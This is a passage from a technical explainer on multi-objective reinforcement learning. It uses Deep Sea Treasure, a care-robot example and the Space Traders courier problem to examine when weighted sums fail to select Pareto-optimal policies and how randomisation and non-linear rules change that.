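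The hypervolumes make the three methods look more alike than they are. The two extreme treasures alone cover 97% of the area, partly because Shah and Jeewa measured from a point 50 steps down the time axis. Dornheim measured from 25 steps without discounting, and the same two treasures cover 66%. The number of solutions and the distance from the front are more informative.

The count for Pareto Q-learning, on the other hand, slightly understates its performance. Shah and Jeewa used a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the value of distant treasures. The treasure of 24 takes 13 steps to reach and is worth 6.78 after discounting, while the treasure of 16 takes only 9 steps and is worth 6.89. The 16 is therefore better on both objectives, and the 24 is no longer Pareto-optimal. Pareto Q-learning missed only the 24, so its nine solutions were the entire front.

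The weighted-sum agents also did as well as they could. Without discounting, the best choice switches from the nearest treasure to the farthest at a weight of 0.128. Discounting raises that weight to about 0.30, and the eleven settings include weights on both sides of it.

The Chebyshev agents found three of the nine solutions, partly because the grid of weights was coarse. If the ideal point is 4 better than the best discounted score on each objective (the margin used in the experiment), applying the rule exactly at the eleven settings selects five treasures (1, 5, 16, 50 and 124). A finer grid would select more. But the agents didn't find all five. Besides the nearest and farthest treasures, they usually found the 3, and in some runs the 74 or the 2. The exact rule doesn't select the 2, the 3 or the 74 at any of the eleven settings.

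The ideal point may explain part of the discrepancy. An agent doesn't know the best attainable scores in advance, so it uses the best values it has seen so far, and its ranking changes whenever it finds a better one. The shift in ranking along the route could also contribute. Shah and Jeewa did not isolate a cause, but they observed that both kinds of agent found some solutions during training and later lost them, and they suspect that each aggregation function favours certain regions of the front. For weighted sums, a simpler explanation is that stopping at a middle treasure is a mistake that further training corrects.

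Shah and Jeewa also ran the two aggregation functions in Four-Room, a larger game in which the agent collects shapes of three kinds and the true front is unknown. They could not run Pareto Q-learning because its tables would have been too big. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71 and Chebyshev aggregation reached 49. The weighted sum also found more solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, though 14 against 11 in the text). Each Pareto-optimal policy, including those that weighted sums select, ranks first under some Chebyshev weighting, so the poorer Chebyshev result must come from the choice of weights or from the learning.

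### A non-linear rule that agents can learn

Agents can learn with some non-linear rules. Dornheim trained a neural network on Deep Sea Treasure with thresholded lexicographic ordering. Under this rule, the agent should first reach at least a given amount of treasure, then take as few steps as possible. The network's inputs were an image of the game and the threshold, so a single network could learn the policies for all thresholds together. The table shows averages over ten runs of 250,000 steps.

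| Method | Hypervolume (maximum 1,155) | Share of the ten treasures found |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 762 | 20% |
| Earlier thresholded method, one run per threshold | 908 | 66% |
| Dornheim's thresholded method | 1,154.6 | 98% |

Only two treasures were missing, each in one run out of ten. The method also did well in a simulation of a factory press that shapes sheet metal, where the objectives were even thickness and low material use. The weighted-sum agent found solutions only near the two ends of the front, while the thresholded agent covered the whole range.

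Thresholds work in Deep Sea Treasure because the submarine collects no treasure until the final step. The treasure still to come therefore always equals the total, so comparing it with the threshold stays correct throughout the journey. Dornheim states the general condition that an objective with a threshold must give no reward before the last step. A time limit would violate this condition. If the rule were "at most 14 steps, then as much treasure as possible", the treasure worth 50 would rank first at the start. After three moves, the treasure worth 74 would be 14 steps away, and an agent that considered only future rewards would go for it and exceed the limit.

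The care robot's threshold would have the same problem if autonomy were added up over a day. A robot that considered only the hours ahead could not tell whether the patient had already had the required amount.

### Non-linear rules in larger networks

Many neural-network agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. To keep each update small, PPO uses clipping, which removes any further benefit from changing an action's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%.

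Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build non-linear aggregation into PPO in four ways:

- They combined the objectives' training signals with a smooth version of the maximum.
- They added a pull towards good solutions that the agent had found earlier.
- They gave more weight to objectives whose scores were close to their worst values, following a formula from bargaining theory.
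- They used a non-linear combination only where clipping was inactive.

All four made training unstable or worsened the results. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to the clipping limit, which suits a fixed combination of objectives. A non-linear rule in effect changes the weights from one batch of data to the next, so the same limit is too loose for some updates and too tight for others. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They describe these failures in an appendix without scores, and they leave Chebyshev aggregation to future work. They concede that their own method, which uses weighted sums, would find only the two extremes in Deep Sea Treasure.

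Ambadkar and colleagues' main experiments show that weighted sums can also fail in training. Suppose an action is good for one objective (+1) and bad for another (−0.9). With equal weights the combined signal is only +0.05, and clipping removes it if the action's probability has already risen past the limit. If PPO clips the two signals separately and weights them afterwards, the second objective still pushes the probability back down. They compared the two orders on a simulated humanoid robot that trades speed against energy use. Weighting first produced a single trade-off and a hypervolume of 150,000, while clipping first produced a range of trade-offs and a hypervolume of 376,000. The objectives and the weighted sum were the same in both cases, so the agent that weighted first missed policies that a weighted sum can select.

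Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report evidence more favourable to non-linear rules in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of test problems in which an agent manages a city's resources. They tried several alternatives to weighted sums for their PPO agents, including ordinary Chebyshev aggregation. A smooth variant of it, which replaces the largest shortfall with a gradual approximation, gave the most robust results when the front was highly non-convex. They too give no figures for this comparison.

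They do give figures for a comparison with three other learning methods. On the two hardest non-convex problems, the PPO agent with smooth Chebyshev aggregation came first, but its average hypervolumes were only 28% and 30% of the maximum. The next-best method reached about 20% on each, and the results varied so much between the five runs that the lead is uncertain. On one of these problems, many of the agent's solutions put resources into an objective that gives no reward below a minimum level of production, but did not reach that level.

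These findings are compatible with the failures that Ambadkar and colleagues describe, because the two groups applied their non-linear rules at different points. Ambadkar and colleagues changed the signals inside PPO, whereas Jiang and colleagues used their rule to compute a single reward and then trained PPO on it as an ordinary single-reward problem. They could do this because their objectives depend on the current allocation of the city's resources, which the agent can observe. The submarine's time score, by contrast, accumulates with each step, and the agent can't tell from the submarine's position alone how many steps it has taken.

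Even if the designer's rule ranks a compromise policy first, the agent may therefore learn a different one, as the Chebyshev agents did when they ended up with the treasure of 3. To avoid this when the objectives are totals that accumulate, the agent needs either a record of what it has collected so far or a method, such as Pareto Q-learning, that puts off choosing among the alternatives until the end.

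## Agents that may randomise between policies

The tram, the care robot's action a4 and the treasure worth 50 are all unsupported because each lies below a straight line between two extreme options. So far, the agent has had to commit to one option. If it may choose randomly between the extremes or alternate between them, and only its average scores matter, it can achieve any average on that line. Some mixture of the extremes then beats the compromise on every objective, so passing over the compromise is not a mistake. This is the most serious limit on the 2018 claim.

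Roijers and colleagues illustrate the point with an example adapted from a 1982 paper by D. J. White. In it, an agent is always in the same situation and chooses among three actions at each step. Action A gives a reward of (3, 0), B gives (0, 3) and C gives (1, 1). The table uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

| Policy | First objective | Second objective | Sum, equal weights |
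|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always B | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Always C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B in turn, starting with A | 15.8 | 14.2 | 15 |
| One fair coin toss between "always A" and "always B" | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If the agent must repeat one action forever, "always C" is Pareto-optimal and unsupported, like the tram, and an agent that judges policies by the lower of their two scores chooses it. But taking turns and the coin toss each beat C on both objectives, so the non-linear rule no longer selects C once either is available.

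An agent can alternate between A and B without randomising. If the discount factor is 0.5 or more and the agent counts its steps, it can reach any point on the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30) by following a fixed sequence of As and Bs. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, choosing A six times, B five times, A once more and then B forever gives (14.998, 15.002).

A very impatient agent does need to randomise to beat "always C". At a discount factor of 0.3, "always C" gives 1.43 on each objective. No other fixed sequence does at least as well on both, because the objective that goes unrewarded first can't make up the loss later. For example, one A followed by Bs forever gives (3, 1.29). Tossing a coin to choose between "always A" and "always B" gives 2.14 on each objective on average.

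The same thing happens to the care robot. Its two supported actions were a1, standing over the patient, and a2, leaving the pills within reach. Mixtures of these beat each of the other three actions:

| Action | Compliance, autonomy | Mixture of a1 and a2 | Average compliance, autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 80% a1, 20% a2 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| a4 | 0.8, 0.3 | 60% a1, 40% a2 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| a5 | 0.65, 0.55 | 30% a1, 70% a2 | 0.65, 0.7 |

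The non-linear rules that selected a4 now select mixtures of a1 and a2. With a threshold of 0.3 on average autonomy, the best policy is 70% a1 and 30% a2, which raises average compliance to 0.85. With the same Chebyshev weights as before, the best policy is about 64% a1 and 36% a2, which averages 0.82 on compliance and 0.36 on autonomy. A hospital that adopted either rule to get a moderate robot would instead get one that stands over the patient at about two doses in three and says nothing further at the others.

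A submarine that goes to the farthest treasure on 40% of its trips and the nearest on the rest collects treasure worth 50.2 in 8.2 steps on average, whereas reaching the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps. This doesn't help if the submarine has air for only 15 steps, because a trip to the farthest treasure takes 19. The argument therefore applies only where policies should be judged by their averages.

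### Why randomising makes the attainable set convex

If a policy with average scores v1 has probability p and one with average scores v2 has probability 1 − p, the mixture's average is

p·v1 + (1 − p)·v2

As p goes from 0 to 1, the average moves along the straight line from v2 to v1. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

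An agent can also toss a coin every time it reaches a particular situation. To find out what such policies achieve, it helps to look at how the agent divides its time. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next situation. Let x(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends in situation s taking action a. If that action earns ri(s, a) on objective i, the average score per step on that objective is

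Σ x(s, a) · ri(s, a)

The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible shares form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, like a cube. The scores are linear in the shares, so the attainable averages also form a polytope.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves this for long-run averages. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves the same for discounted totals. In both cases, every corner can be achieved by a deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation, and every other attainable point is a weighted average of corners.

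When policies take different lengths of time, the share of time an agent spends on each differs from the probability of choosing it. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a 2-minute round and an 8-minute round whenever it returns to its depot. To spend half its time on each, it must choose the short round with probability 0.8, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. Luo and Pappas give the general formula relating time shares to choice probabilities.

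In White's example there is only one situation, so the shares are how often the agent uses A, B and C. The attainable set is a triangle with corners at (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). "Always C" is the corner at (10, 10), but it is not Pareto optimal, because using A and B equally often gives (15, 15). The Pareto front is the opposite edge, from (30, 0) to (0, 30).

Roijers and colleagues point out that a good mixture has to combine neighbouring corners of the front. If the traveller's tram scores (6, 6), tossing a coin between the taxi and the bus gives an average of (5, 5), which is worse than the tram on both objectives. The useful mixtures are taxi with tram and tram with bus.

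Neighbouring policies may also be much more alike than a1 and a2. Luo and Pappas show that two deterministic policies at adjacent corners of the polytope of time shares choose different actions in exactly one situation. Li and colleagues find the same for discounted totals, except when the numbers happen to coincide. A care robot that distinguished many situations might therefore need to randomise in only one, such as when a drowsy patient refuses the evening dose, and could behave predictably in all the others. The switch between a1 and a2 is harsh partly because the example has only one situation.

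### Why every Pareto-optimal average then has suitable weights

When the attainable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal average maximises some weighted sum, possibly tied with other averages. This follows from the supporting hyperplane theorem, which states that a flat boundary (a line for two objectives, a plane for three) can touch a convex set at any point on its edge while leaving the whole set on one side. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the result from a closely related fact about separating two convex sets.

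Let S be the attainable set and v* a Pareto-optimal average in it.

1. Let B contain every vector that is better than v* on all objectives, attainable or not. B is convex. It has no point in common with S, because otherwise v* would not be Pareto-optimal.
2. A flat boundary can separate two convex sets that don't overlap. So there are weights w, not all zero, for which w·s ≤ w·b whenever s is in S and b is in B.
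3. None of these weights is negative. If one were, raising b far enough on that objective would push w·b below w·s.
4. B contains points as close to v* as anyone likes. Therefore w·s ≤ w·v* for every s in S, and v* comes first.

Step 2 is the one that fails when the care robot must choose one of its five actions, because no straight line separates a1 and a2 from everything better than a4. Once the robot may randomise, a4 is no longer Pareto-optimal. The mixture that beats it, at (0.8, 0.4), maximises the weighted sum when compliance has a weight of 2/3.

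The proof rules out negative weights but not zero weights, and where the edge of the set is curved, a Pareto-optimal point can require a zero weight. Suppose the attainable averages fill a quarter of a disc, so that x and y are non-negative and x² + y² is at most 1. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but it maximises the weighted sum only if y has a weight of zero. Starting from that point, reducing x by 0.005 allows y to increase by about 0.1, a rate of 20 to 1. Reducing x by only 0.00005 allows y to increase by about 0.01, a rate of 200 to 1. The rate rises without limit as the move gets smaller, so if y has any positive weight, a small enough move away from (1, 0) increases the weighted sum.

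Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that, in a closed and bounded convex set, every Pareto-optimal point that no positive weights select is a limit of points that positive weights do select. In 1968 Arthur Geoffrion proposed excluding Pareto-optimal points where the exchange rate between objectives is unlimited. He showed that in convex problems the remaining Pareto-optimal points are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum with positive weights.

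A polytope has no curved edges, so the exceptions disappear. Grand-Clément's proof starts from a linear program for finding an attainable average that is at least as good as v* on every objective and has a larger total. No such average exists, because v* is Pareto-optimal. Linear programming duality then gives a number λi ≥ 0 for each objective, such that v* maximises the weighted sum with weights 1 + λi, which are all positive.

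Qiu and colleagues prove that when reinforcement learning agents may randomise between policies, weighted sums of the objectives with positive weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. Allowing zero weights adds policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

### Covering a policy and singling it out

A weighted sum that ranks a mixture first may rank many other policies first as well. In White's example, equal weights give every mixture of A and B a total of 15. If the weight on the first objective rises to 0.51, "always A" ranks first with 15.3, and if it falls to 0.49, "always B" ranks first. Some weights therefore put the even mixture in first place, but none put it there alone, so a designer who wants (15, 15) can't specify it by setting weights.

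Standard algorithms do not solve this problem, because they usually look for a deterministic policy, and some deterministic policy is always optimal for a weighted sum. At equal weights, such an algorithm may return "always A" or "always B". Trying many weights does not help either. Li and colleagues observe that methods which sample weights will almost never sample the exact ratio at which all points on a low-dimensional face of the front are optimal.

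A non-linear rule can single out a mixture. Judging policies by the lower of their two averages selects only (15, 15). A threshold of 12 on the second objective selects 60% A and 40% B, for an average of (18, 12). Qiu and colleagues make the same comparison with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). All mixtures of the two tie under an equally weighted sum, but Chebyshev aggregation can select any of them. Equal Chebyshev weights give (0.5, 0.5), and doubling the weight on the first objective gives about (0.6, 0.4).

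Weighted sums can still help an agent find the highest minimum score it can achieve. Grand-Clément notes that a policy's lowest score equals its lowest weighted sum over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because the attainable set is convex, the agent can calculate the best total for each set of weights and take the smallest of these totals. In White's example, the best total is the larger of 30w and 30(1 − w), which is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 15. This calculation gives the right weights and score, but it doesn't determine how often to use A and how often to use B.

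Adding a constraint or a tie-break to a weighted sum can settle the proportions of a mixture, but the combined rule is no longer a weighted sum. Anyone who wants a particular mixture therefore needs some non-linear element, even if it is only a threshold.

How complicated can the mixture become? Luo and Pappas prove that with K objectives it never needs more than K deterministic policies, all of them Pareto-optimal. The result holds for any aggregation function that is applied to averages and always counts it as an improvement when one objective gets better and none gets worse. The best average under such a rule must lie on the Pareto front, and therefore on a face of the polytope with at most K − 1 dimensions. By a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, any point on such a face is a blend of at most K of its corners. (Luo and Pappas assume finitely many situations and actions, and a process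 that settles into a single set of recurring situations whatever the policy.)

This changes what the 2018 claim can mean for such an agent. Some weighted sum with positive weights ranks each of those K policies first, so at every moment the agent is following a policy that a weighted sum could have selected. The non-linear rule determines the proportions but adds no new component policies. With two objectives, it selects one or two supported policies and how often to follow each.

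Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that monitors a pendubot, a two-jointed robot arm with a motor at only one joint. The sensor sends updates over an unreliable link, and the objectives are to keep the receiver's estimation error low and transmit rarely. Under the best deterministic policies, the sensor waits a set number of steps after the last successful update and then transmits until an update gets through.

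When 30% of messages arrive, the same waiting time is best for every price per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1. Luo and Pappas then replaced the fixed price with a penalty that rises steeply when the sensor transmits around 60% of the time, to represent hardware wear. The best policy under this penalty mixed two neighbouring waiting times.

Ties also affect a fairness result in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026). The paper uses a Gini welfare function, which sorts the objectives' averages and gives the lowest one the largest weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, White's "always A" scores 6, "always C" scores 10 and the even mixture scores 15.

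Siddique and colleagues prove that the policies that weighted sums rank first always include one with the highest Gini score. This is true only if mixtures count among those policies. For example, if A, B and C are the only options, C has the highest Gini score but no weighted sum selects it. Siddique and colleagues also show that randomised policies can be fairer than any deterministic one. In their simulation of managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, the learner that could randomise had the highest welfare scores.

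### When an agent needs the whole Pareto front

Roijers and colleagues start from what the user will do with the policies, rather than assuming, as researchers often do, that a multi-objective algorithm should find the whole Pareto front. They ask whether the aggregation function is linear, whether the agent may randomise, and whether the user knows the function's weights before the agent plans or learns. If the user knows the weights by then, the agent needs one policy. Otherwise, it needs a collection that contains a best policy for every set of weights the user might later choose.

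| Aggregation function | May the agent randomise? | One policy, weights known | Collection of policies, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | One deterministic policy | Deterministic policies that weighted sums select |
| Any increasing function | No | One deterministic policy, which may change over time | The Pareto front, without duplicates |
| Any increasing function | Yes | A mixture of deterministic policies | Deterministic policies that weighted sums select, for the user to mix |

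The Pareto front is required only when the user doesn't yet know the weights, the rule may be non-linear, and the agent must not randomise. Roijers and colleagues call this a surprising consequence that earlier work had apparently not made explicit. An agent that may randomise can find the supported policies with ordinary single-objective methods, store them, and mix them later, even if the eventual rule is non-linear.

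They also suggest that under a non-linear rule an agent may gain by remembering the rewards it has collected. In their example, the rule scores an outcome by the lower of its two totals. The agent has already collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5) to end with (5, 5). If it has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4) to end with (7, 7).

This memory is unnecessary if only averages matter. If the two starting totals are equally likely, an agent that remembers them averages (6, 6), and so does an agent that forgets them and tosses a fair coin to choose between the two additions. This agrees with a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes that, when all objectives share the same process, randomised policies that depend only on the current situation can achieve every attainable average. Memory does help if each run has to go well, because the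 forgetful agent sometimes ends with (9, 4) or (3, 8).

### When chance is unacceptable

Roijers and colleagues accept that randomising can be undesirable or even unethical, and give the example of tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment. Grand-Clément adds that a randomised policy is hard to justify to the people who have to use it, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. If the agent chooses only once and may not randomise, the attainable set is again a set of separate points. The tram at (4, 4) is then Pareto-optimal again, but no weighted sum selects it.

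When the choice is repeated, banning randomisation is not enough to restore the 2018 claim. The care robot could stand over the patient for three of every five doses and leave the pills within reach for the other two, which would average (0.8, 0.4) without randomising. A hospital that also rejects this schedule objects to inconsistent treatment. It can require the robot to treat every dose alike, which makes a4 an unsupported compromise again, or it can make consistency a third objective, which may make a4 supported.

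### When the designer restricts the policies

A designer may allow only certain kinds of policy, such as simple scoring rules, short decision trees or neural networks of a fixed size. If we average the objective values of two allowed policies, no allowed policy need achieve the result, so the attainable set may not be convex.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three permitted policies for allocating a treatment. Action unfairness measures how differently a policy treats otherwise similar people from two groups, and outcome unfairness measures how much their results differ. Lower is better for both. In the table, the weighted sum gives action unfairness a weight of 1/6, and the last column shows the larger of the two scores after each is multiplied by 0.5.

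| Who gets the treatment | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Weighted sum | Larger weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a certain feature | 0 | 0.70 | 0.583 | 0.35 |
| People with the feature, and everyone in one group | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.617 | 0.33 |
| Only that group | 1 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.50 |

The middle policy beats the top one only if action unfairness has a weight below 0.09, and beats the bottom one only if the weight is above 0.21. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects the middle policy. Chebyshev aggregation does select it (last column). Bian and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev aggregation that breaks ties by the sum of the two scores.

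These scores are best taken as given, because Bian and colleagues' formula for generating the data implies an outcome unfairness of 0.9 for the bottom policy. With that value, the top policy would beat the bottom one on both measures, and weighted sums could select either of the two remaining policies.

With the scores as printed, randomising can remove the gap here too. If the unfairness of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of its policies' unfairness, using the top policy with probability 0.6 and the bottom one with probability 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.62), which beats the middle policy. Restricting the form of each policy therefore protects the 2018 claim only if the designer must also deploy a single policy, because choosing at random between two permitted policies restores the averages that the restriction removed.

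### When each objective comes from a different model of the world

An agent that is unsure how its environment works may have several models of it, and can treat its expected reward under each model as a separate objective. Robust decision-making often ranks policies by their lowest expected reward across the models, which is a non-linear rule.

If the models differ only in their rewards, the polytope argument still applies. If they differ in what actions lead to, Grand-Clément shows that the attainable set remains convex for policies that can depend on the past, but may not be convex for policies that depend only on the current state.

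For an illustration, imagine a rescue robot with two maps of a building, one of which is correct. It passes up to two junctions and turns left or right at each. On one map, the way out is left and then left again. On the other, it is right and then right again. Any wrong turn leads to a dead end. If the robot turns left with probability x at the first junction and y at the second, without remembering its first turn, its chances of getting out are

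(xy, (1 − x)(1 − y))

Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives (1/4, 1/4). No other policy without memory does at least as well on both maps, so this one is Pareto-optimal among them. For any weights that add up to 1, its weighted sum is 1/4, while either turning left twice or turning right twice gives at least 1/2. The coin-tossing policy is therefore unsupported, even though the robot may randomise.

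The robot can solve this problem by tossing a coin once, remembering its first turn and repeating it. Its chances are then (1/2, 1/2). This is a mixture of "left twice" and "right twice", and it ties for first under a weighted sum with equal weights. Randomising at each step therefore cannot always replace randomising between whole policies.

However, weighted sums don't always miss policies when a set isn't convex. In Grand-Clément's own example, the policies without memory form a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0) that passes through about (0.67, 2.67), well above the straight line between its ends. The curve bulges outwards, so weighted sums can select every policy on it.

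Even where suitable weights exist, finding the policy they select may be impractical. When the objectives share the same process, standard single-reward methods find it efficiently. When two models differ in what actions lead to, Grand-Clément reports that maximising even an equally weighted sum is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Maximising the worse of the two results is also NP-hard.

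## A courier whose journeys can fail: averages against single outcomes

Every move in Deep Sea Treasure has a predictable result. When actions can fail, an agent with a non-linear rule can go wrong in a new way, and it matters more whether the rule applies to averages or to single outcomes. Space Traders, a small problem that first appeared in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is useful for studying both. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) analyse it in detail in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*.

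A courier has to take a shipment to another planet and return home with the payment. On each leg it chooses among three routes. The indirect route is slow and always safe, the direct route is shorter but has pirates, and the teleporter takes no time but fails most often. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
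|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – | 10 |
| Back | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The success objective scores 1 if the courier gets home with the payment and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of completing the mission. The time objective is the negative of the time taken. The next table labels the nine deterministic policies by their initials, so DI means direct out and indirect back. DI has a 90% chance of success and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units on average, because the courier flies the second leg only if it survives the first.

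The last column gives the values of r at which each policy ranks first under a weighted sum equal to r times the chance of success, minus the average time.

| Policy | Chance of success | Average time | Weighted sum selects it when r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | 22 | above 90 |
| DI | 0.9 | 14.5 | never |
| ID | 0.9 | 19.9 | never |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | 66.7 to 90 |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 | never |
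| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | never |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | never |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | never |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | below 66.7 |

The courier must be as fast as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions. Only II, DI and ID are reliable enough, and DI is the fastest of them.

DI is unsupported. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a courier choosing TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35 would succeed 90.25% of the time and take about 13.2 units on average, which beats DI on both objectives. If only averages matter and the courier may randomise, it can meet the 88% rule in even less time. Using TI for 80% of missions and II for the rest gives an 88% success rate and an average time of 11.2 units. DI is the right choice only for a courier that must follow one deterministic policy.

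### Why the agent learns a slower policy

A Q-learning agent with the 88% threshold would choose DI if it compared the nine policies as wholes. Instead, it compares actions one planet at a time, using estimates of what will happen from there on:

1. At the second planet, the estimated chance of success is 1 for the indirect route, 0.9 for the direct route and 0.85 for the teleporter.
2. The teleporter misses the threshold. The other two meet it, and the direct route is faster, so the agent always flies direct on the way back.
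3. At the home planet, this leaves ID, DD and TD, with success rates of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.765.
4. Only ID meets the threshold, so the agent settles on ID.

ID has the same success rate as DI but takes 5.4 units longer, so it isn't Pareto-optimal. The mistake is in the second step, because the 88% requirement covers all missions, including those that end before the second planet, while the estimates at the second planet cover only the missions that get there. If the courier flew direct on the way out, a 90% chance of getting home from the second planet means an 81% chance of success for the whole mission.

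The agent in this experiment also adds the average rewards of its earlier actions to its estimates. That doesn't help here, because the courier earns nothing on the success objective until it gets home.

Under the 88% rule, ID is still better than II, the only deterministic policy that both meets the threshold and ranks first under some weighted sum. But ID saves only 2.1 units of time compared with II, while DI would save 7.5.

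Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati had described the underlying difficulty in planning under uncertainty in 2007. In their example, the agent ends up in one of two branches, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the whole plan must succeed at least 60% of the time at the lowest cost. The best plan uses a low-cost option in the less likely branch that succeeds less than 60% of the time, because the other branch succeeds often enough to keep the whole plan at or above 60%. An agent that looks only at its own branch can't tell that the low-cost option is acceptable.

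### Remedies and their results

Ding (2022) tried several remedies in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. The table shows how many of each method's 20 training runs, each 20,000 missions long, ended with the correct policy. In some experiments the learning rate, which is how much each new result changes an estimate, fell gradually to zero.

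| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate | Modified problem, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Q-learning | 1 | 0 | – |
| Penalty for failed missions | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Statistics from all missions | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Statistics gathered in a separate phase | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Committing to a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 | 13 |

With a falling learning rate, all 20 runs of unchanged Q-learning ended with ID, as expected from the four steps. The one correct run at a constant rate was due to luck.

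The penalty gives the courier −1 on the success objective when a mission fails, so the equivalent threshold becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. A courier that has flown direct to the second planet now has an expected score of −0.1 from that leg. Flying direct again would bring the total to 0.7, below the threshold, while the indirect route would bring it to 0.9. The courier therefore takes the indirect route back and ends up with DI. But the remedy depends on when the penalty arrives. Ding added an intermediate state that delays the penalty for a failed direct flight, so the expected score on reaching the second planet was zero again, and no run produced DI.

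Another method, which Ding and colleagues call MOSS, estimates how often the courier reaches the second planet and what happens in the missions that don't get there. Let p be the share of missions that reach the current situation. The method values each action as

p · (average total if the agent takes this action here) + (1 − p) · (average total of the other missions)

After a direct flight out, p is 0.9. Flying direct again would make the overall success rate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the courier correctly rejects it.

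To test this method, Ding swapped the travel times of the two legs, which made ID the best policy. The courier should then always take the safe route out, so p should equal 1. But during training it sometimes tries other routes and fails, which lowers the estimate of p. Once the estimate drops below about 0.978, a direct flight back seems to miss the 88% threshold. The agent chose DI in most runs and never ID. Gathering the statistics in a separate phase without exploratory moves helped in only 6 of 20 runs.

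The most reliable remedy makes the courier choose one of the nine complete policies before it leaves and stick to it. In the 2025 journal version by Ding and colleagues, this method failed in only one run across all variants of the problem, provided the learning rate decreased. It does not scale to larger problems, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. Three actions in 20 situations give about 3.5 billion policies.

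Even this method needs a falling learning rate, because a hard threshold magnifies small errors. If an agent uses a weighted sum and a small error in its estimates makes it choose the wrong action, the loss is no larger than the error. With a threshold, a tiny error can make an unacceptable policy seem acceptable. In one run, a few lucky missions in a row raised DD's estimated success rate above 88%, though its true rate is 81%, and the agent temporarily ranked it first.

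The existing form of Pareto Q-learning, which did so well in Deep Sea Treasure, does not solve the problem. It could identify DI at the start, but Vamplew and colleagues note that when transitions are random, such algorithms don't necessarily let the agent work out which later actions belong to the policy it chose. Ding and colleagues report that K-learning, a 2024 algorithm by Vincent, usually finds the right policy in these small problems by basing its choices on the entire journey so far. The memory K-learning needs grows exponentially with the number of situations.

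Policy-gradient methods seem more promising because they adjust a whole policy rather than estimating each action's value separately, which avoids the local comparison that leads to ID. An earlier worry was that these methods tend to produce randomised policies, but Röpke and colleagues found in 2024 that their policies typically became deterministic as training went on. Ding and colleagues recommend policy-gradient methods for future research but did not test them on Space Traders.

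### When each mission is judged by itself

Now suppose the courier aggregates outcomes, applying its rule to each mission and then averaging the results. A single mission either succeeds or fails, so requiring a success score of 0.88 means requiring success. Vamplew and colleagues observe that if no failure is acceptable, only II is suitable.

If a failure is instead as bad as K extra units of time, a mission's score is

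−time − K · (1 − success)

This is a weighted sum of the two objectives plus a constant. K takes the place of r in the earlier table, so the courier chooses TT, TI or II, and never DI. The threshold was non-linear when it applied to a probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1. It is linear when applied to the outcome of a single mission, because success then has only two possible values and a straight line fits any two points.

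A made-up version of the problem with a deadline is different. The customer pays only if the courier gets home within 18 units of time, and the courier's utility is 1 if it is paid and 0 if not.

| Policy | Length of a successful mission | Chance of being paid |
|---|---|---|
| II | 22 | 0% |
| ID | 20 | 0% |
| DI | 16 | 90% |
| TI | 10 | 85% |
| TT | 0 | 72% |
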